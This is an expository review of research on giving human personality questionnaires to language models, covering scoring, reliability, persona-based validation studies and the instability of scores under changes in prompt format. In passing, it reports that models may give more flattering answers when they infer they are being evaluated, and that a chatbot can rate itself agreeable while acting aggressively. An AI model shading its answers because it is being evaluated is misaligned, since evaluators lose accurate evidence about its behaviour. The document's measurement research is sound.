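# The validity of self-reported personality scores from language models, and what changes in the scores can show

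## Personality questionnaires for language models and what validity requires

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", with a scale on which people mark how much they agree. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people. Since at least 2022, researchers have also given them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and converted the answers into trait scores using the same rules as for people. These are self-report scores, meaning that they are based only on the model's answers to statements about itself.

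*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on giving personality questionnaires to language models. It defines a model's "personality" as a systematic pattern in its output and makes no claim about inner experience. The scores are disputed even under this definition. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main complaints, which are that the scores change with the wording and the order of the answer options, and that they often disagree with what the same model chooses in concrete situations. How serious these problems are depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score. It also depends on how much the same questionnaire can show about people, which is less than many readers will expect.

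### The Big Five and two inventories

Most of the research uses the Big Five, the standard model of human personality. Its traits are openness (curious, artistic, original), conscientiousness (orderly, dependable), extraversion (talkative, assertive, energetic), agreeableness (cooperative, trusting) and neuroticism (tense, easily upset). John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, recount how two psychologists in 1936 searched a dictionary and collected almost 18,000 English words that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell later cut the list to 35 variables, and researchers who analysed people's ratings of themselves and their peers on such variables kept finding the same five clusters. The Big Five therefore summarise which descriptions go together across human beings, and a language model's answers may not cluster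 the same way.

Studies often use two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) and the IPIP-NEO-300. The BFI-44 has 44 short phrases, eight to ten per trait. The IPIP-NEO-300 divides each of the five traits into six narrower facets, with ten items per facet. Its items come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection. Because anyone can copy the items freely, they were probably in models' training data. Ye and colleagues count this among the risks of giving human tests to models, since a model may reproduce a familiar pattern rather than show a tendency of its own.

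### From an answer to a score

On the BFI, answers run from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). "Is talkative" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait, so an answer of 4 scores 4. "Is reserved" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait, so the scorer replaces the answer *x* with 6 − *x*. Someone who answers 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to "is reserved" therefore scores 4 on both items. Someone who answers 4 to both scores 4 and 2, an average of 3. The extraversion score is the mean of eight items, three of them reverse-keyed.

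Reverse-keyed items guard against response bias, here the habit of agreeing with every statement. If half the items in a scale were reverse-keyed, a respondent who always agreed would score in the middle. The scales in the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* are not quite balanced in this way. Under its printed key, a respondent who marks 4 for all 44 statements scores 3.25 on extraversion, 3.11 on agreeableness and 3.6 on openness, where only two of the ten items are reverse-keyed. The openness score could be mistaken for a mildly open-minded personality, although it reflects only the habit of marking 4.

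Some test developers knowingly accept unbalanced keying. In *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, Johnson (2014) shortened the IPIP-NEO to 120 items and prioritized consistency among the items over balanced keying. All four of its anxiety items are forward-keyed, including "Worry about things" and "Fear for the worst". This may well have been a sensible choice for human respondents, but it leaves less protection against a respondent that agrees with nearly everything.

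A researcher giving a questionnaire to a model must also make several choices that a printed form settles for a person, including how to word the request. A prompt in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) opens with "How well do the following statements describe your personality?", gives one statement, lists the five answer phrases from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", and includes a warning that any other word or character makes the response invalid. The review *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (2024) describes other approaches. Some researchers require only a number, some rewrite the statement in the third person, and some add a role for the model to play.

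People see all the items of a questionnaire at once, but a model can be given them together or separately. If it gets all 44 items in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the input for later ones, and it may continue a pattern simply because the pattern is there. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) avoided this by prompting with each statement separately, so that order couldn't affect the answers, and by repeating each prompt many times.

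The researcher must also choose how to read the model's answer. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. The researcher can let the model write its reply and record the number or, with access to the probabilities, skip the reply and compare the probability of each option. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues used the second method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), ranking the options by their probability as continuations of the prompt.

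The two readings can give different scores. Suppose a model puts probability 0.1 on "3", 0.6 on "4" and 0.3 on "5". Taking the most likely option gives 4 every time, while the average of many sampled replies approaches 4.2. Repeating a questionnaire reduces sampling noise, but not a bias that is the same in every run. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) gave each of five questionnaires to every model at least three times.

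### What makes a score trustworthy in people

Reliability is how far a score repeats across items, wordings or occasions. A woman who scores high on extraversion in March and high again in June has given a reliable score. The BFI does well here. John and colleagues report correlations between .80 and .90 for people who took it twice, three months apart. They also report values of .75 to .90 for alpha, the usual statistic for agreement among the items of one scale. For *k* items,

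α = (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

and it approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together from one respondent to the next.

Alpha is computed from differences between respondents, so it is undefined for a single model that gives the same answers on every run. Ye and colleagues describe two ways of handling this. Some researchers treat a model as one individual and check whether its answers stay the same when the test changes slightly. Others treat it as a population, give it many different prompts and compute alpha across the resulting answers. Both groups call the result reliability, but a high value means that the model answers consistently in the first case and that the scale's items vary together across prompts in the second.

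Reliability alone is easy to achieve. Adults asked for their height will give very repeatable answers, but those answers don't measure extraversion. A personality score also needs construct validity, the degree to which it reflects the trait that the questionnaire is meant to measure. If an extraversion score has construct validity, the friends of a high scorer should independently describe that person as outgoing.

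People's self-ratings agree fairly well with their peers' ratings of them. John and colleagues reanalysed a large community sample in which three peers had rated each person. Self-ratings correlated with peer ratings at .67 for extraversion and .47 for conscientiousness, with an average of .55 over the five traits. Correlations between one trait in the self-rating and a different trait in the peer rating averaged .09 in absolute value. The gap between these averages matters more than either number, because general niceness or a tendency to give high marks would have raised both. In a second sample of 829 Berkeley students, three different Big Five questionnaires correlated at .75 for the same trait and .19 for different traits.

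People have response biases too. John and colleagues found a small but systematic tendency to agree with items, and it carried over from one questionnaire to another (correlations of .43 to .62), which suggests that it depends more on the person than on the questionnaire. The case for human scores is that such biases are small next to the trait differences and that other observers see those differences as well. This evidence comes from human respondents, so researchers have to collect it again with models as the respondents, even if the questionnaire is the same.

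Measurement invariance means that items relate to the trait in the same way in two groups or conditions, so their scores can be compared. If people in one country read "is reserved" as a compliment on good manners and people in another read it as shyness, two equally outgoing people would get different extraversion scores. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mention in *Humanizing LLMs* that people interpret some items on a widely used mood questionnaire differently depending on their language and culture. The gap in interpretation between a person and a language model could be much wider. An item such as "tends to be lazy" has an obvious meaning for a person, but it is not clear what it would mean for a model. Ye and colleagues call the underlying question construct equivalence and insist that researchers test it instead of assuming it.

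### How well traits predict behaviour in people

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts what the respondent does outside the questionnaire. If conscientiousness scores predict job performance, applicants who score higher should later get better reviews from their managers.

Personality traits predict people's single behaviours only weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the long-standing finding that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about .20. A correlation of .20 explains 4% of the variation in the behaviour. One study described in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* selected, from 200 everyday activities, the ten most closely tied to each trait. Their average correlation ranged from .18 for emotional stability to .36 for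 extraversion, and selecting the top ten from 200 inflates these averages.

This is largely because any single act depends heavily on the situation. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reviews studies that asked students about their traits across a wide range of situations. In one study, stable differences between people accounted for about 12% of the variance, the situation for about 12%, and individual patterns of reaction to particular situations for about 12%. For example, one person might be agreeable in games and hostile in quarrels, while another is the reverse. A questionnaire that averages across situations will therefore be a poor predictor of how someone behaves in a particular quarrel.

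Prediction improves when the behaviour is broad or the question is narrow. Johnson cites earlier work in which some personality scales reached about .40 for the most predictable outcomes, such as how sociable others rated a person, but only about .10 for the least predictable, such as choice of a university major. For narrow questions, Kocielnik and colleagues give about .47 for people's stated intentions about one specific behaviour, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular card game.

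These figures are the standard for judging models' scores. A correlation of .15 between a model's conscientiousness score and its performance on some task doesn't prove that the score is meaningless, since a human score might predict no better. But anyone who hopes to forecast one dangerous behaviour from a broad trait expects more from a model's questionnaire than psychologists get from a person's.

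### Description, ranking and change

Researchers use self-report scores to describe a model ("this model is extraverted"), to rank models ("this one is more extraverted than that one"), or to report a change within one model ("it became more extraverted after the new prompt").

Describing a model, ranking it against another and measuring how it changes each require a different kind of stability in the error. Suppose each model has a true level of extraversion, and the scores of models A and B are both 0.8 points too high. Both scores are wrong, but the ranking is right. If only A's score is too high, the ranking may be wrong, but a comparison of A before and after a prompt is still sound as long as the error stays constant. If the prompt also alters how A uses the scale, and the error falls to 0.3, the measured change is off by half a point.

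Description is the most demanding use, because the error has to be small and the score has to be compared with others. A 3.5 on extraversion means little unless we know what others score. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022), which tested the early models BERT and GPT-2, used the scores of about 1,015,000 people for this comparison. Doing so assumes invariance, meaning that the items work alike in people and models. A ranking of models doesn't need human scores, but it does need items that work alike in every model ranked. A relative change, the difference between one model's scores in two conditions, only needs items that work alike in those two conditions, and neither score has to be correct in itself.

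For this reason, evidence for one conclusion often doesn't support another. Suppose a researcher tells a model to play an extravert and its extraversion score rises from 3.6 to 4.8. The rise shows that the questionnaire can detect the effect of the instruction, but not whether 3.6 accurately described the model beforehand. Similarly, a questionnaire might distinguish a chatty model from a terse one but be too coarse to detect how a small prompt change affects either.

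People use these scores to support different conclusions, and they do not always say which. Surveys compare model families. Dong and colleagues, for example, describe Qwen models as very high in openness and conscientiousness and LLaMA models as lower in conscientiousness and agreeableness, which both describes the families and ranks them. Chatbot designers care about a model's conversational style. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the peer-reviewed version of the work by Serapio-García and colleagues, treats that style as a key factor in effective communication, and a designer who adjusts it relies on measured changes in the scores.

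Questionnaires are attractive in safety work because a few dozen questions take far fewer resources than a long battery of behavioural tests, but they help only if the answers predict the behaviour. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt to shift a model's personality, then compares its task performance with its ordinary performance. That comparison is within one model, whereas regulators might one day want absolute scores. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García warned that rules are pointless "if you don't know what you're measuring".

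Other researchers use a model to stand in for survey respondents. They give it hundreds of persona prompts, each describing a different character to answer as, and treat the answers as if they came from different people. This use requires the simulated answers to relate to one another as human respondents' answers do, which researchers can check with the usual statistics for reliability and validity. It does not require the model to have a default personality.

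## The validation study of simulated respondents

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García and colleagues had each model answer in the role of many different characters, then ran the checks that psychologists run on a human sample. Their revised preprint covers 18 models, as does the peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025). The newest dated model version in the preprint is a GPT-4o from August 2024. The figures for each step come from the preprint and are the strongest evidence so far that these scores measure something.

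### How one model becomes 1,250 respondents

Each prompt begins with an instruction to respond in a way that matches a short description of a person. The researchers drew 50 descriptions at random from PersonaChat, a public collection of fictional profiles. One describes someone who gardens, takes photographs, travels and bakes pies. The prompt then gives an introductory phrase such as "Thinking about the statement", a single questionnaire item and the response scale. The researchers wrote five versions of the phrase and five wordings of the scale, and they treated each of the 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations of description, phrase and scale as one respondent.

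Each of the 1,250 simulated respondents answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, the 44 of the BFI and 75 more from other questionnaires, with each item in a separate prompt, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. Because the same respondents answered every questionnaire, a respondent's extraversion score on one inventory can be paired with the same respondent's score on another, as a researcher would match two forms from the same student.

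The 1,250 simulated respondents are based on only 50 characters, each repeated 25 times with small changes of wording, and two of the 50 are versions of the same widow who wants to be a famous photographer. This repetition makes the significance tests for the correlations look much stronger than 50 characters would justify, though it doesn't make the correlations themselves wrong.

### Agreement between inventories and separation between traits

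Serapio-García and colleagues first computed alpha and two related statistics for each trait, and required all three to reach .70. They then correlated each IPIP-NEO trait score with the BFI score for the same trait across the 1,250 respondents. They counted an average correlation of at least .60 over the five traits as convergent validity, meaning that two tests of the same trait agree.

To rule out a general tendency to give high marks, the third check compares each same-trait correlation with the correlations between different traits:

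Δ = *r*(same trait) − average of |*r*(different traits)|.

A Δ of at least .40 counted as discriminant validity, meaning that the tests distinguish between different traits. In the results below, "B" means billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A base model has had only its initial training on text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions.

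| Model | Training | Alpha, IPIP-NEO (lowest to highest trait) | Same-trait correlation | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | −.55 to .67 | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | .75 to .93 | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | .84 to .96 | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | .95 to .98 | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 13B | Base | .00 to .07 | −.01 | −.05 |
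| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Instruction-tuned | .87 to .93 | .82 | .29 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | .29 to .53 | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | .88 to .95 | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | .95 to .97 | .90 | .48 |

Post-training matters more than size. The 8B version of Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after instruction tuning, did much better than a base PaLM almost eight times as large. No base model passed. Among the instruction-tuned models, bigger ones generally did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the third check is useful. Its alphas are excellent and its two inventories agree, but its scores don't separate the traits well enough to pass.

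Among the Berkeley students, the average correlation was .75 between scores for the same trait and .19 between scores for different traits. The figures are .90 and .39 for Flan-PaLM 540B, and .90 and .42 for GPT-4o. The best models' scores are more consistent for the same trait than the students' scores, but they also distinguish less clearly between traits. One possible reason is that a single cheerful or gloomy detail in a description affects how the model portrays the whole character. The descriptions contain several such details, including "I'm a happy person" and a mention of depression and anxiety.

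### Correlations with related scales

The 75 remaining items belong to 11 scales that should correlate with particular traits if the trait scores mean what they mean in people. Extraversion and neuroticism should correlate with positive and negative mood, and agreeableness should correlate negatively with four kinds of aggression. Conscientiousness should correlate with valuing achievement, conformity and security, and openness with two measures of creative self-image. A trait passed if its correlations were in the expected direction and at least as strong as those reported for people.

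Large instruction-tuned models mostly did well. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at .74 with achievement, .73 with conformity and .59 with security. In base PaLM 62B, openness and creativity were negatively correlated. Model size predicted performance less reliably here, and the smallest Llama 2-Chat model did better than the larger ones on the correlation between conscientiousness and achievement.

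These tests are weaker than the name "criterion validity" suggests. A criterion is normally something outside the test, such as a manager's review, but all 11 scales are questionnaires that the same model answered in the same character. A model that has learned from text that hardworking people value achievement will produce the expected correlation for almost any character it plays. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that two measures may agree because they share a method (common method bias) and that nobody had validated the other questionnaires for language models either.

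Counting a correlation stronger than the human one as a pass is also odd. A very strong correlation is fine for showing that the model links the right concepts, but it is an error if the aim is to imitate a human sample, because real people are less consistent than their stereotypes.

### Adjectives at nine intensities

The second part of the study tests whether instructions can move the scores by degrees. The researchers expanded a psychologist's list of 70 paired adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", to 104 adjectives in 52 pairs covering all five traits. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* later reused the list. Adding words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gives nine levels of each trait. A Level 1 prompt for extraversion describes someone extremely silent and extremely timid, Level 5 someone neither silent nor talkative,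 and Level 9 someone extremely talkative and extremely bold.

Five traits at nine levels, combined with the 50 descriptions, make 2,250 prompts. For eleven of the twelve models tested, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting IPIP-NEO score was at least .80. A rank correlation measures whether higher requests bring higher scores, but not how far the scores move. Mistral 7B Instruct reached .80 on extraversion, but its median score rose only from 2.32 at the lowest level to 3.10 at the highest. GPT-4o's rose from 1.02 to 4.90, nearly the whole scale. Averaged over the traits, scores moved 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

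The prompts mainly changed the scores of the traits they targeted. In one 62B version of Flan-PaLM, median openness stayed near 3.00 when the prompts targeted other traits, although conscientiousness and neuroticism changed more. When the prompts targeted extreme values for all five traits at once, the average change fell to about 2.5 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and to only 0.62 for Flan-PaLM 8B.

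This is good evidence that the questionnaire can detect a difference in the character a capable model is playing. It is a weaker test of measurement, because the prompt nearly supplies the answers. The researchers chose adjectives to match the facets of the inventory they then gave, and took the intensity words from the kind of scale the model answers on. A model told "I'm extremely anxious" needs little more than reading comprehension to mark an item about worrying as very accurate.

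### Whether the traits appear in generated text

To measure personality without a questionnaire, Serapio-García and colleagues gave the same 2,250 character descriptions to four models and asked them to write social media status updates. Three of the models had a target of 1.125 million updates each, and Flan-PaLM 540B had a smaller run. A separate program, Apply Magic Sauce, estimated the Big Five traits from the text. Its developers had trained it on status updates from a research dataset that was never public, so the language models are unlikely to have seen that data.

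The questionnaire scores and the text estimates correlated at .67 on average across the four models, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The text estimates also correlated with the requested levels, with averages for each model between .68 and .82. The weakest correlation was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B, and the strongest was .89, for agreeableness in GPT-4o.

This is the best evidence in the study, since the second measure is neither a questionnaire nor the model's own judgement. But the same prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the updates, and that alone could make them agree. Call the requested level *P*, the questionnaire score *S* and the text estimate *T*. If *P* drives both in a roughly linear way and what is left over in each is unrelated, then

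*r*(*S*, *T*) = *r*(*S*, *P*) × *r*(*T*, *P*).

For GPT-4o, the two correlations on the right average about .97 and .82, and their product is .79. For Flan-PaLM 540B, they average about .96 and .68, which gives .65. The comparison with the observed .67 is rough, because these are rank correlations over the 450 prompts aimed at each trait, while the .67 is an ordinary correlation over all 2,250 prompts. Still, the observed correlation is no larger than we would expect if the questionnaire scores gave no information about the text beyond what was in the prompt.

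A stricter test would compare characters with the same requested level to see whether those who score higher also write more extraverted updates. The data are public, so other researchers could run it.

Another explanation for the advantage over people is that the prompts run evenly from extremely low to extremely high. A sample with so many extreme cases will show a stronger correlation than an ordinary group of people. Some of the wording in the updates may also have come from the prompts. The researchers hoped that a writing task would discourage copying, but "depressed" and "nervous", which are both on the list of adjectives for high neuroticism, are among the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM 540B's high-neuroticism updates. The conservative opinions in its low-openness updates are also to be expected, since the low-openness prompt includes "extremely socially conservative".

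### Variation among prompts and variation among models

All the reliability and validity correlations in the study describe variation among prompts within one model. They show whether scores on both inventories rise when GPT-4o plays a more extraverted character. Determining whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than Llama 2-Chat requires evidence about variation among models, and a high correlation among prompts doesn't guarantee a high correlation among models.

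Suppose model A's characters average 3.2 for extraversion on the IPIP-NEO and 3.9 on the BFI, while model B's average 3.6 and 3.5. The two inventories can correlate at .90 within each model even though model B scores higher on the IPIP-NEO and model A scores higher on the BFI.

In the study, Flan-PaLM's median BFI agreeableness rose from 3.33 at 8B to 3.67 at 62B and 3.89 at 540B. The IPIP-NEO scores showed noticeable increases only for extraversion and conscientiousness. Agreeableness therefore rose clearly with model size on one inventory and hardly at all on the other, even though the two inventories agreed well among the characters within each model. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) treats whether these inventories capture differences across models as a separate question.

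A model with a completely fixed personality could not pass this validation. If it ignored every character description and always answered as itself, it would give the same answers 1,250 times, and the researchers could not compute alpha or correlations from scores that never varied. One model gave identical answers to two items in all 1,250 conditions, and the researchers had to drop those items to calculate reliability.

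For the same reason, the failure of base models is hard to interpret. They may have no consistent tendencies, or they may just be bad at following an instruction to play a character. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding also help models emulate personality. On that reading, the checks measure how coherently a model can hold a character across hundreds of separate questions. Larger instruction-tuned models are plainly better at this, but the ability is different from a model's trait level when nobody has assigned it a character. Every prompt in the validation contained a description, so the study never validated a score for a model given no description.

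The 50 characters also cannot replace a human population. The researchers judged that the repeated personas lacked the random individual variation that factor analysis needs, and their exploratory attempt at the analysis did not recover five clean factors.

### What the authors mean by "synthetic personality"

Serapio-García and colleagues write "synthetic" or "synthesized" personality throughout. They say they aim to quantify "personality traits that may be perceived by humans in LLM outputs", which concerns how the text strikes a reader. Serapio-García told Cambridge Judge Business School that whether these models have a personality is "a loaded question", and warned that a chatbot can rate itself very agreeable and then behave aggressively on real tasks with the same prompts. He described the method to St John's College, Cambridge, as a framework for checking how well an evaluation predicts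 real-world behaviour.

Elsewhere in the preprint, the researchers make the stronger claim that test responses "accurately capture latent LLM personality levels", and they propose using their method before deployment to "proactively predict toxic behavioral patterns". The claim is reasonable if "latent" means the level that the prompt has set. The proposal needs evidence that scores predict harmful behaviour in models whose prompts don't already spell out the trait. One writing task with explicit trait adjectives in the prompts doesn't provide that evidence. The researchers list the single-turn task among their limitations and call for more varied tests.

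*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites the validation study, along with several others, as support for the broad view that "personality assessments for LLMs are valid and reliable". It also names three groups who argue against self-report tests for models, and warns that models may give more flattering answers when they can infer that they are being evaluated.

Amidei and colleagues' own project is close to what the validation study supports. They gave five models completed personality questionnaires, asked them to generate a person to match each one, and then had them answer questionnaires as those people. The answers largely reproduced the original traits. But when Amidei and colleagues raised psychoticism (roughly, coldness and disregard for convention) to its maximum in the input, the share of non-binary people among GPT-4o's personas rose from 29% to 89%.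 This suggests that simulated respondents can return the right trait scores and still poorly represent the people who have those traits.

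## Changes in wording, option order and repetition

If a score describes a model, it should stay the same when a researcher reverses the answer options, rewords the instruction or repeats the test a month later, because none of these changes is related to the trait. Researchers broadly agree on this, but since 2023 they have tested whether scores do stay the same and reached opposite conclusions.

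### Option order and equivalent prompts in 2023

Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, proposed a condition they called option-order symmetry, which requires that the answer to an item not depend on the order of the options. They gave about 1,000 items to five base models of 1.5B to 30B parameters, first with the options ordered from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate" and then in reverse, and recorded the most probable option letter. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3.60 on neuroticism in the original order and 2.38 in the reversed one.

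With the options in their original order, GPT-NeoX-20B chose the first one, "Very Accurate", for 98.89% of the items. If a model always picks the same letter, an item scored *x* in one order is scored 6 − *x* in the reverse order, so the model's two scores for any trait must add up to 6. GPT-NeoX-20B's two scores add up to between 5.95 and 6.00 on all five traits. Its scores therefore reflect little more than its preferred letter and the share of reverse-keyed items in each scale.

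Passing the reversal test isn't enough to show that a score is valid either. Song and colleagues found that when answers stayed the same after the reversal, the models were giving that answer whatever the statement said.

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, moved on to chat models: ChatGPT and the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. They took three prompts from earlier studies and gave each model the 300 IPIP items with all three. One prompt lists lettered options, one lists numbered options, and one just asks for a number from 1 to 5. They also reversed the scale in each. ChatGPT's scores were:

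| Trait | Letters | Letters, reversed | Numbers | Numbers, reversed | Plain 1–5 | Plain 1–5, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 4.03 | 3.32 | 3.68 | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 4.05 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 4.02 | 3.22 | 3.72 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.93 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 3.75 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

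ChatGPT looks very open under the first prompt and rather closed under the plain scale. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the 60 item scores for a trait differed between each pair of prompts. Among the three original prompts, the difference was significant in all 15 comparisons for Llama 2 13B and in 11 of 15 for each of the other two Llama models. ChatGPT's scores differed in 29 of 30 comparisons, but 15 of the 30, as the paper lists them, compare the reversed prompts with one another. The table is better evidence on option order, showing that reversing the scale moved ChatGPT's openness by 0.45 points with letters and by 1.03 with the plain scale.

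Except for agreeableness, the scores in each column are within about 0.3 points of one another, so the prompt predicts the score much better than the trait does. Even neuroticism rises and falls with the other traits. In one condition, all 60 of Llama 2 13B's neuroticism items scored exactly 4, which is hard to explain if the scoring reversed the reverse-keyed items. The scores appear to be averages of raw answers. If so, they still show that the prompt changes how a model uses the scale, but they probably exaggerate how much properly scored traits would change.

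### 2,500 versions of one questionnaire

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, used every combination of five instructions (including all three that Gupta and colleagues used), five wordings of the BFI items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders, which made 2,500 versions. They gave each model 17 to 27 items at a time, in random order.

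For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average score under each instruction, wording, language, label or order differed from the average under all the alternatives by more than 0.15 points in only 7 of 135 comparisons. Reversing the options changed no trait's average score by more than 0.16 points, and no instruction changed one by more than 0.14. The wording of the items had a larger effect: the published differences imply that two paraphrases of the same inventory were about 0.44 points apart on extraversion, averaged over the other variations.

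These averages can hide problems with particular combinations of language and format. About 3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's results were outliers, and nearly all came from versions in Arabic or Chinese with numeral labels and a descending scale.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, during which OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with another. No trait score differed from its average by more than 0.17 points. They concluded that the scores had not changed, although one of their ten statistical tests, for the highest agreeableness score, found a significant difference. This is weak evidence that scores are stable over time, because it covers only four months and one old model.

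### Two standards of stability

Gupta and colleagues count a questionnaire as unstable if two equivalent prompts give significantly different scores. Huang and colleagues count it as stable if a model's scores vary less across versions than scores vary between people. The same data can therefore fail the first standard and pass the second. In Huang and colleagues' tables, which cover 2,500 results, even a difference of 0.05 points between instructions is statistically significant, though it is too small to matter for most purposes.

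The definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Under Gupta and colleagues' original prompts, ChatGPT's three openness scores have a standard deviation of nearly one point. That is more than the 0.7 found among people, so the scores fail both standards. Huang and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy arose because Gupta and colleagues took the most likely answer instead of an average. That seems doubtful, since both teams ran their models at or near temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Differences in the inventories, the number of items per prompt and the scoring are more likely causes.

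Comparison with human norms is also a generous standard. Huang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, against 0.7 to 0.9 among people. But the human figure mostly reflects real differences between people, whereas all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's variation is error. A fairer comparison is how much one person's score varies from one sitting to the next, which psychologists estimate as

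error = SD × √(1 − retest correlation).

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a retest correlation of .85, the middle of the range that John and colleagues give for the BFI, one person's scores would vary across retests with a standard deviation of about 0.31. GPT-3.5-Turbo's spread is then similar to a person's or slightly larger. That is still a respectable result, because the model was tested in ten languages and people are usually retested in only one.

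The other models were less consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Huang and colleagues call "various LLMs" consistent in their abstract and name GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro in their conclusion, but they formally compared only GPT-3.5-Turbo with human norms. In their appendix, the standard deviations are 0.46 to 0.53 for Gemini-1.0-Pro. For GPT-4-Turbo they are 0.72 to 0.87, about as wide as the spread among people. Huang and colleagues describe the fourth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, as less consistent, yet GPT-4-Turbo's spread is larger on four of the five traits. GPT-4-Turbo therefore seems to fail the standard that they applied to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

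Models resemble one another more than people do, so the human spread is the wrong comparison for ranking models. The four models' average agreeableness scores all lie between 4.07 and 4.30, a range narrower than the spread of any one model's scores across versions of the prompt, so a single prompt could rank them in almost any order. The models are easier to rank on neuroticism, where GPT-4-Turbo scores 1.48 and the other three score over 2.1.

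### Single answers and trait scores

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, with more than two million answers. They used the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They compared 23 open models by size, and a separate experiment on reasoning added others, including two Claude models. They asked one question at a time, usually leaving earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and measured the standard deviation of the answers to each question over 250 runs.

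Tosato and colleagues' main test shuffled the questions. At temperature zero, any change in an answer had to come from the questions and answers before it. Larger models varied less, but even models with over 400B parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. The paper gives no other spread as a number and presents the remaining comparisons as charts and significance tests. It also warns that larger models may look steadier partly because their scores are more extreme, since an answer already at 5 cannot go any higher.

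Next, they used 100 paraphrases of each question. In models under 50B, rewording made no significant difference to the spread beyond what shuffling already caused. It increased the spread in the larger models, though there were only four of these. This may be because larger models respond to small differences in meaning that smaller ones miss. If so, some of the variation is a reasonable response to a slightly different question.

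Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models under 50B parameters much less consistent, but it made the four larger models more consistent. It is therefore safer to ask a small model each question in a fresh conversation.

Reasoning made answers less consistent from run to run. The spread grew with reasoning effort in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and it was larger with reasoning than without in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude models. Despite this, the models were often more confident in each final answer. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification each time and answers to match it. They ran this experiment at temperature 0.6, which adds some randomness to the choice of every token. Some of the increase may therefore come from sampling, because a long chain of reasoning has many more tokens where a random choice can change the answer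 than a single-digit reply does.

They also rewrote the human-centred items, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects". The spread in scores did not change significantly, so the human-centred wording does not fully explain it.

From these results, Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. This conclusion goes well beyond their data, which are answers to questionnaires. Their standard deviation of 0.3 is also for single questions, while a BFI trait score averages the answers to eight to ten. For a trait with nine questions, the standard deviation of the score would be 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 if the errors on each question were independent, and 0.3 if all nine scored answers moved together. The actual value is probably in between, and any value in that range is compatible with what Huang and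 colleagues found for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Huang and colleagues had also tested item order and found no significant effect on average trait scores. But they compared the average over many shuffled orders with the average for one fixed order, so if some shuffles raised a score and others lowered it by the same amount, the effects would cancel out.

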